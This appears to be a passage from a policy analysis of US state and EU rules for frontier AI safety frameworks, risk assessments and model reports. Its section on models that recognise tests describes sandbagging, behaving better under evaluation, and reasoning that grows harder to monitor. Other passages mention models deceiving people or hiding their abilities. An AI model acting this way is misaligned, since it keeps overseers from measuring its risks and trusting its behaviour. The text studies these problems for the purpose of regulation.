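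The legal framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations and to holding back a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't assign particular safeguards to any cyber tier. To prove that OpenAI had broken the commitment to hold back a model, an investigator would probably need an internal document in which OpenAI itself had judged the risk too high. Some other commitments are impossible to break. For example, OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts, so it would comply even if it consulted none. The easiest commitments to check concern paperwork, such as reassessing the framework at least every 12 months.

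The company's own policy can have stricter consequences than its legal framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Astra's abilities, as OpenAI describes them, also seem to place it in tier 3 of the legal framework, but that framework's public text attaches no specific safeguard to the tier.

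Anthropic similarly divided its documents shortly before SB 53 took effect, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal document and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it too has tiers. Anthropic says it builds on practices the company has followed for years. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and objects that its tiers come with no binding mitigations. The same objection applies to the cyber tiers in OpenAI's public text.

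If SB 53 binds only the document that a company names as its legal framework, the company can rewrite its other framework without giving the public any reasons. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and February 2026. According to Gallagher, the fifth dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

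A prosecutor might argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework also count as frameworks under SB 53, which defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. Both appear to fit that definition, and OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices. But the law requires a developer to write and comply with "a" framework, and a company could reasonably answer that it has done so. Even if that answer succeeded, the separate ban on misleading statements could apply if a company falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy.

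### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI faced the first prominent accusation that a company had broken the law by ignoring its own framework. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications (where it scored 90%) and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it activated safeguards against misuse by hackers.

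The Midas Project alleged that this was only part of what the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework also called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

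OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In the system card, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

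Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous. According to Gallagher, two other commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. All three are critics with an interest in strict safety rules, but a reading from before the dispute also fits the Midas Project's interpretation. When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, a forum post called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The post was a summary, however, and its author may not have considered whether autonomy was a further condition.

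The wording matters so much because the two sides largely agree on what OpenAI did. According to the system card, OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledges there that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a "Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal use. If the framework required full safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's own account makes a breach hard to deny. But if it required them only for models that were also highly autonomous, OpenAI may have complied.

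Whether it did would then depend on how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI had no reliable way to measure. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also contains some evidence for the critics' view. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model and found it still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That could count as long-range autonomy, but without a threshold nobody could show that OpenAI was wrong to disagree.

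OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the additional safeguards even under its own interpretation of the framework.

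SB 53 gives courts no guidance on how to read an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract clause against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but when a law imposes penalties they sometimes give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, which would favour OpenAI. OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not breaches of the framework.

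The duty to explain changes raises a similar problem. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. If the new wording only clarifies the old rule, the substance has not changed. But if the old rule covered every model with High cyber capability, the new wording narrows it, and SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish a justification. This assumes the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February, since SB 53 does not make every company policy binding.

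California's attorney general could have tested these questions, but when Nolan asked, the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May has no rule linking a cyber tier to safeguards against misalignment, so a similar complaint about a later model would be much harder to bring under SB 53.

### Do the laws reward vague promises?

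The Midas Project could make its case because the Preparedness Framework contained a fairly specific rule. Critics of the state laws argue that if a company can face penalties for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, its lawyers will advise it to write vague promises.

Gallagher illustrates the problem with an earlier case at xAI. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but under that law the published limit and score would have given an attorney general a relatively simple case. If xAI had written only that it "considers honesty when deciding whether to deploy", nobody could have accused it of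 breaking its framework.

Precise rules can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could have forced the company to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But legal penalties could add to that pressure at any company, since the staff who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold would also be deciding whether their employer has to meet a burdensome legal duty.

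It is hard to tell how much of the vagueness comes from the law. Gallagher also argues that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a company like OpenAI, whose value is given in the article as $730 billion. If so, the fine alone gives such a company little reason to weaken its framework. Companies may worry more about publicity from a court case or about having to hand over internal documents. They may also avoid precise rules for sincere technical reasons, because a test that is informative this year may be too easy for next year's models.

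Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, regards SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as arguably a strength. Legislators who wrote thresholds into the law in 2025 could easily have chosen tests that were useless by 2026. This is a good argument against putting technical details in a statute, but it doesn't show that the companies should write them. American companies follow accounting rules written by an independent expert board that a federal regulator supervises, and Gallagher proposes something similar for AI.

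Supporters of the current laws can point to the requirement that developers publish their reasons for changing their frameworks. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition increased. The requirement should work when a company wants to remove a clear commitment from its legal framework, because journalists and competitors will read the explanation. It does not help when a framework was vague from the start, and it may not cover the voluntary policies where companies keep their more detailed commitments.

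Industry standards could supply the missing detail. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards and best practices, so a widely accepted standard for cyber thresholds would make it awkward for a company to publish vaguer thresholds. But the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would help to write such a standard, acknowledges that setting and evaluating these thresholds can be difficult. OpenAI's legal framework cites ISO 42001 and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but both cover general risk management and don't specify how capable at hacking a model may be.

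Regulators could also demand more detail. New York's DFS office can add reporting and publication requirements by rule, so it might require every framework to name the tests behind each threshold and the safeguards that follow. Companies would then gain less from vagueness, at least in New York, and a developer that publishes one framework for the whole country would probably include the extra detail in it. The Code already requires signatories to describe the safeguards for each tier and justify their criteria for accepting risk. A signatory that stays vague on those points fails to meet the Code even if it follows its own framework.

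## The risk assessment and Model Report under the EU Code

A safety framework sets rules for all of a company's models. A company that signs the Code must also apply those rules to each model with systemic risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable and explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. None of the three laws requires a more detailed account of a model's risks.

The legal basis is the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which gives the developer of such a model four duties:

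- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks and theft.

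The article is short and doesn't specify how thorough an evaluation must be. The Code fills in much of the procedure.

### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 allows a company to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests from a European standards body. Meeting a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Article 55 provides no such presumption for following a code, and Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's opening objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

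The benefit of signing the Code is mainly practical, since a signatory knows in advance what the AI Office will check. For signatories, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, according to its *General FAQ*.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same four duties but must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

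Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but a revised version will not automatically bind existing signatories, since the Commission plans to invite them to sign again. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about compliance on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk.

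In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. In addition, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

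The list doesn't show which of the 21 have taken on the Safety and Security chapter, and many probably have no model it would apply to. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties, according to their statement on *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. They also warned that hundreds of models could cross the computation threshold within a few years.

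### An invented model, from scenario to release

At a minimum, signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market. In the example below, a fictional developer assesses a fictional model for cyber offence. All tiers, scores and estimates are invented.

**Identifying the risk and writing scenarios (Measures 2.1 and 2.2).** Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether to include it. The developer then writes a scenario in which a gang of five people uses the model to break into an electricity distributor's network and cut off a city's power. The gang's members can program but have never attacked a well-defended network.

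The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail. The developer's choice of scenarios affects how strong its tests must be, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. A developer that considers only amateur attackers can use weaker tests than one that also considers professionals.

**Gathering information (Measure 3.1).** The developer gathers some evidence from sources other than the model. It searches incident databases for past attacks on electricity companies, reads the research literature, interviews security experts and checks what competing models can already do.

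**Evaluating the model (Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3).** The developer builds 40 simulated company networks and tells the model to break into each one without human help. The model breaks into 14, fails on 21 and refuses to attempt the other 5.

The Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, for example because the developer used enough tasks and kept them out of the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers would get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and developers must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tests.

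The developer must also use state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning techniques that bring out the model's full abilities, which might include giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. Where appropriate, testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could do the task.

Here the fictional developer has no version without refusals, so it must decide how to count the five it got. The model scores 35% if they count as failures and 47.5% if they count as successes. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra and counted refusals as successes. Counting them this way makes a developer more likely to overestimate a model's abilities than to miss a dangerous one. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but objects that OpenAI's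 system card does not distinguish it from a purely technical one.

**Modelling the risk (Measure 3.3).** A risk model traces the route from the model's abilities to the harm. In the scenario, the gang has to find a way into the distributor's network, move through it, reach the equipment that controls the power supply and switch the power off before anyone intervenes. The 40 simulated networks provide evidence about the first two steps. For the other two, the developer relies on experts on electricity grids.

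**Estimating probability and severity (Measure 3.4).** The developer's experts expect 20 such gangs to attack an electricity distributor in the coming year. They think the model would raise each gang's chance of success from 1% to 3%, which gives 20 × (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.4 extra successful attacks a year. If each successful attack causes €200 million in damage, the expected extra damage is €80 million a year.

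Given the same test scores, another group of experts might expect five gangs to try, each with a chance of success that rises from 1% to 1.5%. Their estimate would be 5 x 0.005 = 0.025 additional attacks, or €5 million a year, which is one-sixteenth of the first figure. The test doesn't show which group is right, because it didn't measure how many gangs would try or how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones. Either estimate, or one expressed in words, would satisfy the Code if the developer used state-of-the-art methods to reach it.

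**Comparing the model with the risk tiers (Measure 4.1).** The developer's framework puts a model in Tier 2 if it can break into at least 50% of the test networks and in Tier 3 if it can break into at least 90%. The Code requires measurable tiers that refer to the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The developer must also apply a safety margin that allows for the possibility that tests underestimate the model, that its abilities improve later or that its safeguards fail. The fictional developer uses a margin of ten percentage points, so it treats any score of 40% or more as Tier 2. The model crosses that line if refusals are counted as successes, but not if they are counted as failures. If the margin were two points, the line would be 48% and the model would stay below it under either method.

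The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no minimum. Even ten points is arguably too small a margin for a test of only 40 networks. A model that broke into 15 of them would score 37.5% and stay out of Tier 2, but a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on similar networks would extend to about 53%.

**Deciding whether to proceed (Measure 4.2).** The fictional developer counts refusals as successes and concludes that the model is in Tier 2. Its framework requires safeguards against misuse at that tier, which the developer hasn't yet built, so it judges the risk unacceptable. A signatory in this position must not proceed until it has taken measures to make the risk acceptable and assessed the model again.

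This rule covers developing a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. But the Code doesn't require a full assessment until the model is about to go on the market, so a company could use a new model internally for months after running only quicker tests.

The Code also requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing the risk. A signatory can do this by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products, and by making other arrangements for oversight and internal audit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these provisions, identifies the division of responsibilities as the part that most needs clarification.

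**Adding safeguards (Measures 5.1, 6.1 and 6.2).** The developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks and hires testers to try to get round it. They succeed in six of 200 attempts, or 3%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 - 0.97^50, or about 78%. The developer therefore suspends any account after three blocked requests, which reduces the probability to about 9% per account, although attackers could still open more accounts.

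The filter would be useless if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere, so the developer also needs a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These attackers must include company insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code doesn't list foreign governments, which have far greater resources, so a developer must include them only if it expects them to attack.

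With the safeguards in place, the developer repeats the assessment. Its experts now estimate 0.02 additional attacks a year, down from 0.4, and the developer decides this is acceptable.

Anyone with the right access could repeat parts of this assessment, but other parts depend on the developer's judgement.

| Step | What another party could reproduce | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Whether the developer assessed all four specified risks | Which other risks are systemic |
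| Writing scenarios | Nothing | Which attackers and targets to imagine |
| Gathering information | Searches of public sources | Which sources matter, and what experts say in interviews |
| Evaluating the model | The score, given the same model, tasks, tools and settings | Which tasks to use and how to count refusals |
| Modelling the risk | Tests of individual steps in an attack | Which steps matter and how they connect |
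| Estimating the risk | The arithmetic | Most of the numbers that go into it |
| Applying the tiers | Whether the score exceeds the line | Where to draw the line and how wide a margin to use |
| Deciding whether to proceed | Whether the decision follows from the framework, if the framework is precise | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Adding safeguards | The filter's failure rate against a given set of attacks | Whether real attackers would do better, and how much protection is enough |

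Laboratories can reproduce a score and still disagree about the final decision. A second laboratory could confirm that the model broke into 14 networks but reject the developer's conclusion because it would have chosen harder scenarios or a wider margin.

### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report puts these results and judgements in front of the AI Office. The Code requires it to include:

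- a description of the model, how the company developed it, how people use it or are likely to, and how it should behave, including the standing instructions (the "system prompt") that it receives before each conversation (Measure 7.1);
- the reasons why the company considers the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and an account of how it decided to proceed (Measure 7.2);
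- the results of the risk assessment, including estimates, assumptions, all relevant test results and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards (Measure 7.3);
- descriptions of the safeguards and security measures, the limitations of the safeguards, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months (also Measure 7.3);
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outsider evaluated the model (Measure 7.4);
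- information about wider changes in the risk, such as a new training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow (Measure 7.5).

The reasons for accepting the risk matter most because they connect the evidence to the decision. The AI Office can't learn from a table of test scores why a company considers a model that scores 47.5% safe enough to release. The justification must be "detailed" and explain the safety margins. In the invented case, the developer would have to argue that its filter, account suspensions and security keep the number of additional attacks near 0.02 a year, and that this number is acceptable. The AI Office could check the filter's failure rate, ask why the estimate fell by a factor of 20, and ask whether the developer's experts had considered gangs that open hundreds of accounts. But neither the Act nor the Code gives a number to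 compare with 0.02.

Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves companies to decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements. Each company would record its decision at every point, with its reasons. Obvious entries would include how to count refusals and how large to make the safety margin. The AI Office could then compare companies and ask why one always chose the more lenient option. The list would not establish which option was right, and Martino Lena doesn't intend it to. She thinks regulators can't be expected to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so quickly.

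The conditions under which the reasons would fail are easier to check, as long as the developer makes them specific. The fictional developer might write that its argument no longer holds if someone publishes a method that gets past the filter in more than 10% of attempts, or if new tools let the model break into 90% of the test networks. Outsiders could find out if either happened. A condition like "the threat landscape changes significantly" would be much less useful, because the developer could always deny that a change was significant. The Code requires companies to list "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, so the AI Office could object to a list that omits an obvious one.

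The AI Office can use raw evidence to check the report's accuracy to a limited extent. The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which show what the model did. If a model did something alarming in 5% of its test runs, five random samples would miss it 77% of the time (0.95^5), and the AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but it would need to suspect that five were not enough. The company must also hand over test runs that materially affect its understanding of a risk, but it decides which ones those are.

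Signatories must also keep records, including detailed descriptions of their evaluations and the key decisions in their risk assessment, in case the AI Office asks for them. These records could show, for example, that a company's safety staff had argued for a wider margin.

### When the AI Office receives the report and what the public sees

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still immediately provide an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in the risk. The public could therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results behind the company's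 argument.

The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. For example, one of the listed conditions may have come true, the model may have gained new tools, or a similar model may have been involved in a serious incident. If the company plans a change that requires an update, such as further training that makes the model more capable, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. Otherwise it must finish them within a "reasonable" time. It must give the AI Office access to any update within five business days of approving it.

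For its most capable models, a company must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

A company can also avoid some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The company then needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If the new model meets these conditions for every risk, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. These exemptions are sensible for a small model that does less than one already on the market. But the older model need not have gone through the Code's assessment. Any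 model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the comparison if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they need not publish one for a similarly safe or safer model. They can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and the safeguards, but a company could provide these without publishing its test scores, its estimates or the conditions under which its argument would fail.

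Companies sometimes volunteer more information. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly outlined how its safety work lines up with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such an outline helps readers understand a company's procedures, but they would need evidence about a particular model to judge whether its risk was acceptable.

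### How a Model Report resembles a safety case

Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller claims that engineers can support or refute. For example, the claim that a platform can survive a fire might depend on claims about its alarms, fire walls and escape routes.

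The Code doesn't use the term, but a Model Report has most of the same parts. It contains a claim that the risk is acceptable, an argument for that claim, test results and other evidence, and the conditions under which the argument would fail. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. The signatory has promised to explain why its model isn't too dangerous, so the AI Office doesn't have to begin by proving that the model is dangerous.

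The Code requires a detailed justification but doesn't require the company to break it into smaller claims or link each one to particular evidence. A report could contain hundreds of pages of test results and only a few paragraphs explaining why they show that the model's risks are acceptable. AI Office staff would then have to reconstruct the argument before they could look for gaps in it.

A larger difference is what happens after the company submits the document. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain responded by requiring operators of offshore platforms to submit a safety case to the safety regulator, and a platform cannot operate until the regulator has accepted it. A signatory of the Code can release its model on the day it delivers the Model Report, without waiting for acceptance, and the AI Office has no duty to reply.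 If the AI Office later finds the argument weak, it can demand more information, test the model itself or require changes, but people will already be using the model. So if the AI Office says nothing after a release, that is not evidence that it found the argument convincing.

If models needed prior approval, a regulator with few specialists could delay useful ones without examining them well. Developers release new models every few months, whereas oil platforms stay in service for decades. The Code's drafters thought the AI Office's safety unit needed 100 staff even for the present system.

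### Weak benchmarks

Article 55 requires "standardised protocols", but in 2025 few existed for the most serious risks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a review for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, covered the available tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The review found cybersecurity benchmarks "quite mature" but those for manipulation and loss of control at an early stage. Developers were working on their own frameworks, without common standards.

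Two of the study's examples show the difficulty. In one test of manipulation, an AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money to it. The result is easy to count, but an AI that fools another AI may not be able to fool a person, let alone an electorate. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites a measure of the length of tasks that a model can complete by itself half of the time. A model probably needs this kind of ability to escape human control, but the measure doesn't show whether it would try.

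The study predates the Code's final text, and researchers have since had more than a year to improve their tests. Yet *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, found that developers' methods, baselines and reporting formats still differed too much for easy comparison, even for biological weapons, one of the risks they have studied most. It also found that evaluators paid less attention to "trusted access" programmes, under which approved users may get a version of a model with different risks. The paper recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work, and a named response for each capability threshold.

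To compensate for weak benchmarks, the Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art and to include open-ended testing. It also suggests methods such as simulations and studies that compare people working with and without the model. The safety margin must reflect the remaining uncertainty. If researchers later develop a much better test, or show that an old one doesn't predict real-world behaviour, the company must update its Model Report.

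These requirements should stop a company from relying on an obsolete quiz when better tests exist. They cannot help much when even the best test is poor, because a company can then meet a state-of-the-art requirement with weak evidence. The rule on tiers adds to this problem. A company must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks, though for other systemic risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Two of the four are manipulation and loss of control, for which Vanschoren found the least mature benchmarks. A developer may therefore define precise tiers using a test that does not measure the relevant risk.

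### Models that recognise tests

Recent models often detect when someone is testing them, which can distort the results. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also behave better during a test of its behaviour than in ordinary use.

The second problem can be large even if the model rarely misbehaves. A model might secretly ignore its instructions in 4% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, the developer should expect to see about four cases (0.4%), whereas 1,000 real tasks would produce about 40. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 4%.

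The Code's definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and the Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. Extra training on the test tasks can help expose such sandbagging, because it may bring out an ability the model was hiding. The Code also suggests that developers document how a test differs from real conditions, measure how well the model can evade oversight, and read its reasoning, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering.

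Reading a model's reasoning is a useful check only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing and people or monitoring software can interpret it. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. The company still released the model, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further decline in its ability to monitor reasoning. But much of the evidence that a model is aligned comes from testing its behaviour, so a developer in this position relies more on alignment just as one way of checking it becomes weaker. The Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of what a company should disclose in its Model Report, but doesn't make such a model unacceptable.

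Monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss, since most users aren't testing the model. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to collect information about how their models behave in use. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and analysis of usage logs and hidden reasoning. A developer that checked 1,000 real conversations with the example model, which ignores its instructions in 4% of tasks, would have a good chance of noticing the discrepancy if its reviewers could recognise the behaviour. But for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, a single failure could cause the disaster the assessment was meant to prevent.

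## Public reports and confidential summaries under the state laws

Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives a company's full argument about a model, and the public sees at most a summary. California and New York rely more on the public. A developer publishes a transparency report about each frontier model it releases, and neither state requires it to send officials a fuller version. Apart from incident reports, the main risk documents the states receive are confidential summaries about models that large developers use internally.

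### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists seven items that every frontier developer has to include:

- the address of its website;
- a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
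- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Most of these facts would fit on a product label. Anyone can check them by visiting the website or trying the model in French, but they reveal almost nothing about how dangerous the model is. A large frontier developer must therefore add summaries of four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its safety framework;
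- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

A company can put all of this in a system card. Companies already commonly published test results in system cards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the law changed little for those that did it well. It matters more for a company that would otherwise release a flagship model without any safety report.

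SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test, a format or a minimum result. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective" reporting, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company might write: "We tested the model for weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. We found all three risks to be low. One outside firm took part. Our safety committee approved the release." Each sentence answers one of the four requirements. A report that found a very high risk would also satisfy this part of the law. An attorney general could object that such a short text is not a summary, but the law sets no minimum length.

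The duty also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and the developer's framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. Suppose a developer releases ten small updates, and each raises the model's score on a hacking test by three percentage points. If the framework compares each update only with the version before it, the developer may never have to publish a new report, even though the score has risen by 30 points.

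The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out the same seven items and four summaries for New York's report. But the DFS office could use its rulemaking power to make companies publish the number of questions in each test and human experts' score on them.

### What companies publish

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, goes well beyond the four-sentence minimum. In it, OpenAI reports test scores and outside evaluators' findings and explains its safeguards. It also describes ordinary product settings, such as a control that lets users choose which websites the model may visit, and warns that internet access can expose passwords and other credentials. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to leave out most of this information.

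Some reports describe the limits of their own tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size would need more than 500 trillion tokens of training data to reach the state threshold, so the report was almost certainly voluntary. Its biological tests cover knowledge and experimental design. The report notes that other abilities could also help someone in the real world, and that giving models good tools can hide differences between them. The state laws don't expressly require such caveats.

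The most detailed comparison of these documents covers reports published before SB 53 became law. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. They checked how each report covered each chemical or biological benchmark against STREAM, a list of what outsiders need to know to judge a test. Two analysts usually scored each benchmark separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the scores became final.

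Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove the company's conclusion wrong. The reports documented individual tests less completely than these totals suggest. For its best-documented benchmark, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. The Gemini report met no more than five of 19 for any benchmark.

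Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about faults in virology experiments, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, an improvement that the easier format had not shown. In the Gemini report, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests.

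These findings are more than a year old, and the companies may have improved since. But a report's conclusions also depend on the company's framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, found that frameworks from five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. A company with such a framework can report that its model stayed below a threshold without giving readers a number to compare with the model's score.

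### Confidential summaries of internal use

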